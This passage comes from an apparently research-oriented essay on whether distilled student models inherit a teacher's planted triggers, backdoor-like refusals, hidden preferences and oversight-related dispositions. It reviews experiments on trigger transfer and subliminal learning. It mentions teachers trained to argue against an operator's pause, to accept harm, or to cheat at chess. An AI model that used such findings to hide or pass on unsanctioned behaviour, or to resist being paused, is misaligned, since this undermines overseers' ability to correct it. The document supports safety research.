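No student answered more than 6% of the harmful requests when the trigger was present. For three of the six triggers, the student answered no more often with the trigger than without it, and the largest increase was three percentage points. De Muri and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of the triggers, which appeared in at most about 1% of the Alpaca instructions. Even those instructions probably taught the student little, because most Alpaca instructions are harmless and the teacher can show the planted behaviour only on harmful requests.

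The students kept refusing, as they had at the start. A successor distilled on prompts that never concern the log might likewise keep doing whatever its earlier training had led it to do.

Four of the six teachers showed the planted behaviour in less than a quarter of triggered cases, so there wasn't much for their students to inherit. But the most reliable teacher showed it in 93.3% of triggered cases, and its student showed it in 2.0%. In later experiments, De Muri and colleagues found that behaviours tied to features common in the distillation data can carry over to the student.

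Inheritance also depends on whether the student learns from the teacher's text or its probabilities. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Gemma teachers to refuse any request containing a trigger. They distilled each teacher into a copy of its base model and into a smaller model of the same family. Students trained on the teacher's text refused 1.72% of triggered requests on average, slightly less than the untrained models' 2.19%. Students trained on its probabilities refused 20.47%.

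That second average includes triggers made of common words, which transferred best to students. For the three triggers that were a made-up word or an arbitrary number, students trained on the teacher's probabilities for 3,000 ordinary questions refused about 22% of the time with the trigger and 3% without it. Individual results ranged from 6.5% to 46%, and students built on the teacher's base model refused about twice as often as the smaller ones. Most of these results come from a single training run, but they suggest that a teacher's probabilities on ordinary questions can contain some information about a response that those questions don't prompt.

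### French answers learned from number sequences

An October 2026 experiment, *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), removed the subject matter from the training data altogether. Its three teachers were copies of Qwen3.5-9B trained to answer in French when a prompt included a female name. Their training set had 226 such prompts with French answers, plus 226 prompts with male names and 2,057 with no name, all answered in English. The teachers then answered in French for 95.5% of the female names they had trained on and 95.1% of new ones, and never answered in French otherwise.

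Each teacher next continued lists of whole numbers. The researchers trained a student, a new copy of the same base model, on each teacher's continuations, which contained no names and no French. They tested each student on 400 questions per condition.

| Prompt | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female names from the teacher's training | 15.0% | 16.8% | 38.8% | 23.5% |
| New female names | 11.8% | 12.2% | 36.8% | 20.2% |
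| New prompt wording | 10.2% | 13.5% | 28.2% | 17.3% |
| Male name or no name | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

This contradicts a strict reading of the argument, under which training can't favour one student over another in situations that the prompts leave out. A student that always answers in English could continue number sequences just as the teacher does. If matching those outputs were the only influence, we wouldn't expect students to use French more often after "Maria" than after "Mark". A general drift towards French would be less surprising, but these students also acquired the condition that triggers it. Premise 4, that nothing else in the process selects a student that agrees with the teacher, is therefore false in at least this setting.

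However, a developer who wanted the French answers could not have relied on the students to give them. The students answered in English after about three in four of the female names, and one used French more than twice as often as the others.

The result also depended on several special conditions. The students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, limited to tokens that can occur in a number sequence. The researchers removed continuations that the untrained model would have produced anyway, then kept the half most characteristic of the teacher. They trained the students on the remaining 90,000 or so examples 16 times. Teacher and student also shared a base model. In another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, which involved counting letters, nothing carried over to a student whose base model differed from the teacher's.

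The last condition was restricted fine-tuning. The researchers applied LoRA, a method that freezes a model's original weights and trains a small set of added ones, only to the attention layers. When they also applied it to the other layers, at the same rank (which sets its size), students answered in French at most 1% of the time. Dubiński and colleagues acknowledge that restricting LoRA to attention is not standard practice. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) claims more broadly in its title that LoRA is responsible for this kind of transfer from unrelated data.

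One student picked up the behaviour without matching its teacher's probabilities. It was trained on number sequences as plain text, and its rate of French after female names reached 17.0% before falling to 8.5% by the end of training. It needed 4.5 million sequences, 50 times as many as the other students, and its teacher had been given the behaviour by a different method.

Counting French answers may also understate what the students inherited. Using a female name instead of a male one in the prompt raised the log-probability of a French answer relative to an English one by 42.1 in the teachers and 12.0 in the students. The researchers always took the student's most likely word at each step, so the answer could stay in English even after a large shift towards French. In some other training setups, the name shifted the probabilities without producing any French answers.

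### The same response with a different boundary

Even a student that gives the planted response may not have inherited the teacher's disposition, because it may respond under different conditions. A November 2026 study, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, measured this directly. The trigger was the string "tq", and the response was a fixed sentence of refusal. The researchers also tested six control strings of the same length, such as "zx" and "qv", which had no planted meaning. They define selectivity as

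S = A − (C₁ + C₂ + … + C₆) / 6,

where A is the rate of refusal with the trigger and each C is the rate with one of the control strings. A model that refuses only for "tq" has a selectivity of 100 points, while one that refuses equally often for any odd string has a selectivity of zero.

Sumit and colleagues distilled teachers of three or four billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, each into a smaller model of the same family. The student learned from the teacher's text and its probabilities on 3,000 prompts. Unlike in the French experiment, 150 of these contained the trigger. In some runs the trigger appeared at a random place in the instruction, and in others always at the end. The figures below are averages over three runs.

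| Model | Trigger position | Refusals with trigger | Refusals with control strings | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen teacher | Random | 96.3% | 51.4% | 45.0 |
| Qwen student | Random | 16.1% | 18.6% | −2.6 |
| Qwen teacher | End | 99.5% | 99.0% | 0.5 |
| Qwen student | End | 95.0% | 43.7% | 51.3 |
| Gemma teacher | Random | 99.9% | 14.1% | 85.8 |
| Gemma student | Random | 79.2% | 25.5% | 53.7 |
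| Gemma teacher | End | 99.7% | 13.1% | 86.6 |
| Gemma student | End | 97.4% | 16.9% | 80.5 |

When the trigger came at the end, the Qwen teacher and student refused at almost the same rate. But the teacher also refused after almost any odd string, while the student refused after fewer than half of the control strings. When positions were random, the Gemma student refused more often than its teacher with the control strings and less often with the trigger, so its refusals depended less on the trigger than its teacher's did.

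The trigger's position also mattered. Gemma teachers trained with the trigger only at the end also refused when it appeared inside the instruction, in 44%, 84% and 89% of cases across the three runs. Their students refused in only 10% to 14% of these cases. In the log example, the equivalent would be a student that protects the log when a request is worded as in training, but not when the same request is worded differently.

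To find out how much came from the teacher, Sumit and colleagues trained other students on the same prompts without a teacher. These students learned from human-written answers to the ordinary prompts and from the fixed refusal for the 150 prompts with the trigger. With the trigger at the end, the Gemma students reached a selectivity of 77.1 points without a teacher and 80.5 with one. The examples alone were enough to teach them nearly the same boundary, so it would be a mistake to credit most of it to inheritance.

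The small Qwen student did need the teacher. Its selectivity was 1.3 points without one and 39.8 when it was trained on the teacher's text but not its probabilities. Both sets of training data had the same refusals for the triggered prompts, so the difference came from the other 2,850 answers. Sumit and colleagues suggest that a teacher's prose is easier to imitate than human writing, which may leave a small student more capacity to learn the rare cases. If so, a teacher's ordinary answers can help a student learn a rare behaviour without containing any information about it.

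When the researchers left out all the triggered prompts, selectivity was within half a point of zero in every family. Sixty triggered prompts were also too few for the Qwen student with the trigger at the end, whose selectivity was 0.8 points.

### How these results can all hold

The experiments differ in how much the training data revealed about the planted behaviour, which explains most of the apparent conflict.

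| Study | Student's starting point | Training data | Trigger in training prompts | Student's response to trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Muri and colleagues | Same family | Ordinary instructions | About 1% at most | 0.7–5.7% |
| Dubiński and colleagues | Same base model | Number sequences | None | 15.0–38.8% |
| Sumit and colleagues | Smaller model, same family | Ordinary instructions | None | 0–2.4% |
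| Sumit and colleagues | Smaller model, same family | Ordinary instructions | 5% | 16–97% |

When the training data show the trigger and the response together, the student can learn the behaviour from those examples, but the examples also influence which inputs the student treats as triggers. When the data show neither, the student can learn the behaviour only from the slight effect that planting it had on the teacher's other outputs. Dubiński et al. did a lot to strengthen that effect by selecting the most characteristic outputs and training on them many times. De Muri et al. and Sumit et al. used more ordinary distillation and found little or no transfer of rare triggers.

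The responses also differed in how easy they were to learn. De Muri and colleagues' student models would have had to overcome their own safety training to answer harmful requests, whereas Qwen had no comparable obstacle to answering in French.

Scoring may explain some of the remaining difference. Sumit and colleagues counted a refusal only if it began with the exact planted sentence. When Mansurov and colleagues counted only exact sentences, they got 0% for every student, but with a judge that accepted other wordings, they found refusal rates of up to 85.5%. Some of Sumit and colleagues' students that never saw the trigger may therefore have inherited a tendency to refuse in their own words.

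The evidence supports a weaker version of premise 4. Ordinary training data can favour a student that shares the teacher's rare behaviour, but with rare triggers the effect was usually small and varied considerably with the method. The argument's conclusion still holds in these experiments, because no student trained without the trigger responded to a rare trigger nearly as reliably as its teacher did.

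### Whether a planted trigger resembles a value

Evidence from planted behaviours applies to values only if a planted behaviour is a reasonable stand-in for a value. The case for treating it as one is strongest when a teacher's good conduct depends on a narrow rule. For example, if a teacher protects its log because its developers trained it on a few hundred examples about logs, that training is much like planting a behaviour.

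A value learned in broad training probably differs from a planted trigger, since it may belong to a general habit that a student can also pick up from the teacher's ordinary work. A planted trigger has no such connection, because researchers choose an arbitrary condition and train the teacher to behave normally whenever it is absent. Mansurov and colleagues make a similar distinction, arguing that a broad property changes a teacher's outputs in many places, while a conditional one barely affects them when the trigger is absent.

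They have some evidence for this. They trained a Qwen teacher on science exam questions and had it generate number sequences. A smaller student trained on those sequences scored 56.3% on other questions from the same exam, compared with 47.4% for a student whose teacher had not been trained on the exam questions. Planted refusals did not carry over through the same kind of data. But knowledge of science is not a value either, and the Gemma students barely improved on the exam, including a smaller one with plenty of room to improve.

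In an example closer to conduct, Dubiński and colleagues altered a model's internal activations so that it cheated against a chess program, then trained students on number sequences it generated. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. This tendency carried over more strongly than the French answers did, perhaps because the student already had it to some degree. A successor already somewhat inclined to respect oversight might likewise pick up more of that inclination from a trusted teacher. However, the two experiments used different models and methods of planting the behaviour, so the comparison is only suggestive.

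Experiments with planted behaviours could also overstate how much students inherit from their teachers. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models narrowly trained on material such as false facts and bad medical advice, and reports that this training leaves readable traces in their internal activations. If such traces also affect a teacher's unrelated outputs, students may pick up a planted behaviour more easily than a value that developed gradually alongside everything else the teacher learned.

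How well the teacher learned the planted behaviour also matters. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes that a model with a planted behaviour should show it reliably, remain as capable as before, and otherwise have natural outputs and activations. Several of the teachers above don't meet these criteria. One of De Muri and colleagues' teachers gave the planted response in only 10.3% of triggered cases, and another gave it in 12.7% of cases without a trigger. The Qwen teacher that refused after almost any odd string had not learned the intended condition, so a student that copied it faithfully would not have learned it either.

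Values also apply to situations that share a meaning rather than particular wording. Of these triggers, the female names come closest to that, and the students extended the French answers to names their teachers had never trained on. Sumit and colleagues also tried a sentence asking the model to keep the regulatory climate in mind. The Qwen student refused after it 96% of the time, nearly as often as the teacher, but it also refused 56% of the time after unrelated control sentences, compared with 45% for the teacher. For the log, a boundary that is too wide would mean needless questions to the staff, which is a much less serious mistake than one that is too narrow.

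Planted triggers therefore model an isolated rule fairly well but a general habit poorly. A developer who sees a teacher protect its log usually doesn't know whether a rule or a habit is responsible. Testing the teacher in related situations, such as requests to delete backups or turn off alerts, would give some indication. If the teacher asks for confirmation in those cases too, its students will probably inherit more of the behaviour than the results with arbitrary triggers suggest.

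## Whether shared inductive biases make the student agree anyway

One objection to premise 4 is that the student and teacher share inductive biases, so among the students that fit the prompts, training tends to produce one that generalises like the teacher.

### Prior times fit

A formula from probability theory makes the reply more exact. Let P(s) be the chance that the training procedure would arrive at student s before any prompts constrain it. Let F(s) be high when s reproduces the teacher's answers and low when it does not. The chance that training ends with s is then

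P(s | prompts) = P(s) · F(s) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the chances add up to one. Gradient descent does not literally compute this, but the formula separates the influence of the prompts, F, from the inductive bias of the procedure, P. Students with zero loss all have the same F, so their relative chances depend only on P.

Suppose only three students match the teacher on all of the million prompts. One asks before it does anything hard to undo, one asks only before it destroys a user's files, and one has a patch for requests that stop the log. If their values of P are 6, 3 and 0.001 in a million, training produces them about 67%, 33% and 0.01% of the time.

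The reply depends on two assumptions. The first is that teacher and student have similar priors, so that whatever is easy for one to learn is easy for the other. This could hold even for a new architecture, because a language model's prior includes the effects of pretraining, and developers pretrain most models on much the same text. The second is that the teacher's disposition is the natural continuation of its ordinary behaviour, so that a learner that saw only that behaviour would acquire the disposition too.

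Similar priors are not enough without the second assumption. A student with exactly the teacher's architecture and pretraining has the same inductive bias, but if the teacher protects its log because its developers trained it on 300 examples about logs, the student lacks those examples. Developers often add such examples because the model did not behave well without them. In those cases, the model evidently would not have learned the disposition from ordinary work.

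### Why shared starting weights help

The best theoretical support for the reply concerns a student that starts from the same weights as its teacher. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) had a teacher with a preference for owls write sequences of numbers. A copy of the original model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. They also proved a result that helps explain this effect, which they call subliminal learning.

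Let Δ_T be the small change in weights that turned the shared starting model into the teacher. Let J be the table of slopes of the model's outputs on some prompt, with one entry for each pair of an output and a weight. For a small change, the teacher's outputs differ from the starting model's by about J·Δ_T. The student starts with exactly this gap. If it takes one gradient step of size η to reduce half the squared gap, its weights change by

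Δ_S = η · Jᵀ · J · Δ_T.

The inner product of the two changes, which is positive when they point in broadly the same direction, is

Δ_T · Δ_S = η · ‖J · Δ_T‖² ≥ 0,

because a squared length cannot be negative. With the KL divergence as the loss, a weighted squared length takes its place and the conclusion is the same. Nothing in the argument depends on what the prompt is about, so it covers number sequences as well as contracts. And if the teacher's change was itself a gradient step that reduced some loss, the student's step reduces that loss too, or at worst leaves it unchanged to first order.

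However, the inner product can be zero. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) derives a version of the result that guarantees nothing unless the teacher's training input and the student's training input activate related features.

We can also infer little about any particular behaviour from a positive inner product. In a model with two weights, for example, the teacher's change might be (3, 4), while the outputs on ordinary prompts depend only on the first weight. Training to zero loss then changes the student's weights by (3, 0). The inner product of the two changes is 9, so the student has moved broadly in the teacher's direction, but its behaviour on other prompts depends on how both weights affect it.

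| Behaviour outside the prompts | Change in the teacher | Change in the student |
|---|---|---|
| First weight | +3 | +3 |
| Sum of both weights | +7 | +3 |
| Second weight | +4 | 0 |
| Second weight minus first | +1 | −3 |

In the last row, the student moves away from the teacher. The theorem guarantees progress on the teacher's total change in weights, which reflects everything the teacher learned. Protecting the log may be a small part of that change.

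*Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation* (2021) proves a related result for linear models trained to convergence. With at least as many data points as weights, the student recovers the teacher's weights exactly. With fewer data points, it learns only the projection of those weights onto the directions the data cover, as in the example.

### Many steps and distant teachers

The slopes in J change as the student trains, so the proof covers only the first small step. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, checked what happens afterwards in a small network. The network had one output for each of the ten digits and three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. They trained the teacher to recognise handwritten digits using the ten digit outputs. They then trained the student, which started from the same initial weights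 as the teacher, only to match the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise.

Over 100 runs, the students read digits with an average accuracy of 55%, compared with 10% for guessing. To first order, the training steps that matched the spare outputs also improved digit reading about 78% of the time. The two gradients were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.0075, but the small benefit accumulated over training.

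Kitkana and Arora then removed from each step the part that would have improved digit reading. Accuracy fell to 10%, but the distillation loss curve looked the same as before. This clearly demonstrates underdetermination, because two groups of students fitted the teacher equally well and only one could read digits. It also supports the reply, because ordinary training produced the group that could, while the other group required a deliberate intervention by someone who knew which ability to remove.

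The spare outputs on noise are unusually informative, though. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, compared that set-up with one much closer to the log. To make the teacher, they trained a network to recognise both digits and items of clothing, then continued training a copy with the labels for trousers and sandals swapped. The student started from the unaltered network and learned only to match the teacher's digit outputs on pictures of digits. If it then confused trousers with sandals, it had picked up the error from those outputs.

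Convolutional networks, a standard design for images, passed on almost none of the error. A very small student with a simpler design swapped the two labels 41% as often as its teacher, and wider versions of that design passed on less. Simulated quantum networks passed on 95%. Zhang and Chen attribute this order to how much of the relevant change in the teacher's weights shows up in its digit outputs. They estimate about 0.11 for the small classical network and 0.73 for the quantum one, on a scale where 1 means all of it does.

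All of these students had the same architecture and starting weights as their teachers, so sharing both does not ensure that a hidden behaviour carries over. The networks were tiny, though, and language models may mix their tasks together more thoroughly. Some language-model students learned to answer in French from number sequences, which suggests that this sometimes happens.

The teacher's distance from the starting weights also matters. When Zhang and Chen trained teachers with spare outputs further from those weights, the students at first improved along with the teachers and then got worse, because the approximation behind the proof no longer held. A trusted assistant has usually been trained extensively from its starting weights. Stanton and colleagues found that starting a student from its teacher's initial weights did not improve agreement, which is consistent with the theorem because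 it guarantees only the direction in which the student moves, not how far.

### From one model to another

A successor with a new architecture cannot start from the teacher's weights, so experiments where the teacher and student are different models are more relevant to it. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used Pythia and OLMo, two families of small language models with well-documented pretraining. They trained teachers to favour a particular animal, had them write number sequences, and trained students on the numbers. They counted the runs in which a student gave the animal a higher probability than any control student did.

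| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia, different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different initial weights and pretraining text | 37% | 2.5 |
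| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Some preference carried over in every row, so none of these shared properties is necessary. By chance alone, only about 4% of runs between Pythia and OLMo would probably beat every control. But the effect is much weaker between different models, and the medians include only runs that beat the controls. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that damaged the student's language skills.

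*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap with larger models. They trained a Qwen and a Llama model on a million number sequences from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named the cat as its favourite animal in 57% to 80% of answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student did so in a few percent of answers, up from none in 1,000 before training. They ran each setting once.

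Dubiński and colleagues found that a skill carried over to a student built on the teacher's base model but not to one built on a different model. They trained a Qwen teacher to count letters in a string of words, then trained students on its answers to unrelated instructions. The student built on the same Qwen model improved from 27.3% to 44.1%, and to 59.8% under settings that favoured transfer. A Nemotron student scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control student and 9.8% before any training. Nemotron could learn the task, since direct training raised its accuracy to 80.9%.

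In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for the difference. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activations to shift its behaviour. They found that an instruction to love cats acts on the teacher much like such a vector, and that the student learns a similar one. When they undid the student's change along that direction, more than half of the effect disappeared.

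Some effects of a vector of this kind, such as more talk of cats, are related to the trait in any model. Others are accidental, such as a slight preference for certain numbers, and depend on how one model's weights are arranged. Number sequences carry only the accidental effects, so there is no reason to expect a different model to connect them with cats. Blank and colleagues tested this by steering models with their own vectors. Steering usually made a model better at predicting text from a biased copy of itself, but steering OLMo made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that adding the same random noise to the weights of both teacher and student made transfer stronger, presumably because it created more accidental connections for the two to share.

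Preferences pass more readily between different models when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. Using on-policy distillation, Tang and colleagues found that a preference for bears carried over in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and in 13 of the 30 it carried over more strongly than from a teacher built on the student's own base model. They had screened the text for references to bears, but the teacher's probabilities still covered every word, including "bear". When they trained on only the teacher's likeliest words and removed animal names from the loss, almost nothing passed from a small Pythia model to a larger one. The training signal had therefore contained the preference explicitly. This is somewhat encouraging for a developer, because a teacher that cares about oversight might give words such as "log" or "confirm" slightly higher probabilities in ordinary work.

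### A teacher's caution in its science answers

Number sequences are unrepresentative of the prompts developers would use to train a successor. Tang and Yen used ordinary questions and answers in the experiment with harm-avoiding and harm-accepting teachers described at the start. Their experiment is the best evidence so far that a disposition can pass between model families in this way.

They made the two teachers from Qwen3-32B with 22 short scenarios, each with a careful and a careless continuation. In one, an operator proposes pausing the model to investigate a fault, and the model either supports the pause or argues against it. On the test that sets a business goal against a risk of human harm, the original model avoided the harm 51% of the time, the harm-avoiding teacher 56%, and the harm-accepting teacher 25%. Both teachers scored about the same as the original model on science questions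 and refused harmful requests about as often.

Tang and Yen drew the distillation questions from a pool of 16,364 on science, technology and mathematics, keeping only those that every version of the teacher had answered correctly at least once. The students were Qwen2.5, Ministral and Granite models.

| Student | Before training | Original teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher | Gap between the last two (points) |
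|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35% | 46% | 31% | 59% | 27.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 14% | 25% | 19% | 34% | 15.2 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 24% | 45% | 28% | 52% | 23.5 |

The two teachers differed by 31.4 points, so the Granite students reproduced about three-quarters of the difference from answers that were all correct and unrelated to safety. Granite and Ministral are the most informative cases because the Qwen student comes from the same developer as the teachers. With two more training runs each, the average gaps were 23.2 points for Qwen and 19.6 for Granite.

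The teachers' answers differed partly in small choices of wording. At about 2% of positions, the two teachers would have continued the same text with different words. Leaving these positions out of the loss cut Granite's gap from 23.5 points to 9.5 and Qwen's from 27.7 to 19.6. Leaving out the same number of random positions barely changed Qwen's gap and did not reduce Granite's. The effect remained when another model paraphrased the answers. It also remained when the students wrote their own answers and the teachers scored them, although the gaps shrank to 7 points for Qwen and 9 for Granite.

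Unlike arbitrary numbers, explanations of science have a meaning that different models share, and a cautious teacher may explain things slightly more cautiously. Feng and colleagues found support for this in a related case. They checked published answers to everyday instructions from a teacher told to favour Catholicism. A filter had removed every visible reference to Catholicism, but about one answer in 200 still contained a suggestive word such as "grace" or "reverence". In one setting, students trained on a newly generated set with a stricter filter named Catholicism about half as often.

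The study's results were weaker with teachers made from a Mistral model. The gap was about 14 points for the Qwen student, 6 for Ministral and less than 1 for Granite. The teachers themselves differed by 27 points, so there was a large difference to inherit. These figures fit poorly with the idea that similar models inherit more, because Ministral comes from the same developer as the teacher but inherited less than Qwen. Tang and Yen do not identify the cause.

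On two tests of harmful requests, the choice of teacher had no consistent effect on how often students complied. The teachers hardly differed on those tests either, which weakens this as evidence against inheritance. The result does show that the shift in the students was fairly specific and did not make them more careful in general.

### When the architecture fills in the gap

If the training data fit two rules, the architecture may determine which one a model learns. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does Syntax Need to Grow on Trees?*, set up such a case with English questions. Turning "The dog will sleep" into "Will the dog sleep?" could mean moving either the first auxiliary verb in the sentence or the auxiliary of the main clause. The two rules give different questions for "The dog that can bark will sleep", where the first rule produces "Can the dog that bark will sleep?"

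They trained networks of several designs on examples that fitted both rules, then tested them on sentences where the rules gave different answers. Across their tasks, only networks with a sentence's tree structure built in consistently preferred the clause-based rule. Students with different designs could therefore learn different rules from the same examples, so a successor with a new architecture could follow a different rule from its teacher.

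Those networks learned from correct answers rather than from a teacher. In *Transferring Inductive Biases through Knowledge Distillation*, Abnar, Dehghani and Zuidema (2020) asked whether a teacher's outputs could make up for the difference in design. They distilled recurrent networks into Transformers, and convolutional networks into simpler ones, on tasks where the teacher's design gave it an advantage. The students generalised more like their teachers as a result, including on inputs unlike the training data. This gives the reply some support, because it suggests that a teacher's probabilities can convey some of its inductive bias. However, the teacher's advantage applied to a whole task, such as recognising digits that had been moved or resized, and affected the answers to a great many inputs.

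Models that never learned from each other also agree more than one might expect. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) compared pairs of image classifiers, some with different architectures. For many changes in the type of image, a pair's agreement rate on the new images was a nearly linear function of its agreement rate on familiar ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that, on one set of tests, when two language models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If the questions had four options, independent random errors would match a third of the time.

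So the assumption of similar priors has some support, even across designs and developers. But two classifiers could fall exactly on the line and still disagree about every picture of one rare object. Shared errors can also work against the developers. If most models tend to treat a logging service as just another process, and the teacher is an exception because of its training, similar priors make it more likely that a successor will behave like most models than like the teacher.

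### Whole characters and narrow rules

Work on how broadly language models generalise gives some support to the other assumption, that the teacher's disposition follows naturally from its ordinary behaviour. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model to write insecure code and found that it became misaligned in many unrelated ways. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) found this broad change easier to produce than misbehaviour confined to the narrow domain, which they produced by adding a penalty for departing from the original model elsewhere.

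One explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, and fine-tuning mostly changes which one it plays. Becoming a careless assistant is then a simpler change than becoming one that is careless only about code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) gives this idea some support by identifying an internal feature, linked to a "toxic persona", that strongly influenced such behaviour.

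If this is right, a student that learns from a conscientious teacher's contracts and spreadsheets may take on a conscientious character, which would ask before it stopped the log. This could also explain why some students became more careful about human harm after training on science answers. On this explanation, P in the formula is much higher for a student with a coherent character than for one with an exception, as the reply requires.

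Feng and colleagues' experiments suggest that developers can influence this preference for simple solutions. When they trained students on 25,800 number sequences from the cat-loving teacher, students named the cat 3% of the time if training could change all the weights, and 87% of the time if it could change only the smallest LoRA adapter. With 500,000 sequences, students acquired a strong preference for cats with or without this restriction, which corrects the claim in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on LoRA. Repeating a small set many times helped much less than adding new examples. These results give some reason to think that more prompts help even when none concerns the disposition.

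However, Feng and colleagues suggest that restrictions help most when the disposition is simple, and that a complicated one needs more capacity. When they repeated the French-answer experiment, transfer was strongest with medium-sized adapters. Students with all weights trainable never answered in French, although their distillation loss was just as low. A conditional rule is more complicated than a preference for cats, which is roughly the same everywhere, because the student must also learn when the rule applies.

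A coherent character does not determine what a student does in every case either. Conscientious people disagree about whether stopping a logging service needs permission, and a student could be conscientious in general but not see the request as a matter of oversight. The persona account seems most plausible for conduct that any decent assistant would share. It helps much less with a rule that this teacher's developers chose, such as asking about logs but not about caches.

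### What an average shift leaves open

The harm-avoidance figures are averages over many scenarios. If scenarios like the one with the log made up 1% of the test, Granite could have no gap in those and a gap of 23.7 points in the other 99%, and the average would still be 23.5. The test scenarios also state the danger openly, for instance as a 5% chance of minor injuries to pedestrians, whereas a request to free up memory doesn't mention any danger.

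One of Tang and Yen's results bears on this difference. They put their students in situations where the proper way to do a task kept failing and an improper tool was available. When the tool had an openly harmful name, students of the harm-accepting teacher used it more often than students of the harm-avoiding teacher, for both Qwen and Granite and under all six kinds of pressure. The pattern was less uniform when the tool had a harmless-sounding name, even though its description still mentioned the consequences. If a change of name can blur the difference between students, it is risky to assume that they will detect a threat to the log in an ordinary maintenance request.

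Whether a student shows an inherited trait can also depend on its system prompt. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* found that an inherited preference for an animal weakened or disappeared when researchers changed the system prompt between training and testing. One change only replaced a sentence naming the model as Qwen with one naming it as ChatGPT. A successor will probably run under a different system prompt from the one used in its distillation.

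Some evidence suggests that students inherit a teacher's tendency along with a rough boundary on where it applies. The harm-avoidance test included scenarios that put only property at risk and so didn't call for caution. The harm-avoiding teacher chose the practical option in 87% of these, five points less than the original model. Its Granite student did so in 82%, compared with 86% for the original model's student. The student's caution therefore spread to harmless cases about as much as the teacher's did. This is encouraging, but the distinction between injury and property damage is one of the broadest a model could learn, and the log requires a far finer one.

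The reply is therefore right that a student's behaviour outside the prompts is not arbitrary. A developer who distils a careful teacher has some reason to expect a more careful student, and would be wise to avoid distilling a careless one. However, none of these experiments shows a student from a different model family than its teacher reproducing an exact condition that its training left out.

### Matching the teacher's internal states

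Developers who want to strengthen the similarity can train the student to match the teacher's internal activations as well as its outputs. This might help in the example with two weights, where the student never learned the second weight because the ordinary outputs depended only on the first. If the student also had to match an internal value that depended on the second weight, it would learn both weights and agree with the teacher in every row of the table.

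Zhang and Chen's results with spare outputs support the same conclusion. A student that matched six extra outputs on random noise acquired nearly all of its teacher's skill with digits, because those outputs revealed most of the change in the teacher's weights. The digit outputs alone revealed little of what the teacher had learned about clothing. Internal activations contain far more than six numbers, so they could reveal much more about a language model.

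But their students had the teacher's architecture and starting weights, and a successor would have neither. Its activations may differ in number and have no natural correspondence with the teacher's, so developers have to train a translation between the two. A flexible translation could make the activations match on the training prompts even if the student organises its knowledge quite differently. A simple one, such as a single linear map, is less likely to do this but may be too rigid for a different design. Blank and colleagues found that steering helps a model mostly with its own text, which suggests that a direction inside one model may not have the same effects as its counterpart inside another.

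The teacher's activations on the developers' prompts must also contain something relevant. If the teacher checks whether a step can be undone each time it edits a spreadsheet, its activations may reflect this even when its answer does not, and a student that learned to represent the same thing would be more likely to protect the log. But if the teacher does not use its rule about logs in spreadsheet work, its activations there may contain no trace of the rule, and matching them perfectly would not help. The developers would then need prompts on which the teacher does use the rule.

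## Whether broader prompts close the gap

Premise 3, that the most important situations are rare or missing among the prompts, depends on which prompts the developers choose. They could write prompts about logs, backups, alerts and permissions, and make such prompts much more common in training than in use. If they cover enough kinds of situation and oversample the dangerous ones, the student learns from the teacher's answers in the cases that matter, and the developers rely much less on inductive bias.

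### Coverage as a ratio

Let d(x) be the probability of prompt x in distillation and u(x) its probability in use. Let e(x) be how much the student disagrees with the teacher on x, which cannot be negative. Suppose no prompt is more than C times as likely in use as in distillation, so that u(x) ≤ C · d(x) for every x. Then

Σ u(x) · e(x) ≤ Σ C · d(x) · e(x) = C · Σ d(x) · e(x).

The average disagreement in use is therefore at most C times the average disagreement in distillation. Pagnoni, Gramatovici and Liu (2018) prove this in *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* for settings where the inputs change but the correct answers stay the same. Distillation fits that description well, because the teacher's weights determine its probabilities for a given prompt wherever the prompt comes from.

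Suppose system administration makes up 5% of prompts in distillation and 50% of requests in use, and no other kind of request becomes more common. Then C is 10, so a student that disagrees with the teacher on 0.1% of the distillation distribution will disagree on at most 1% of requests in use. It reaches that limit only if all its disagreements concern system administration.

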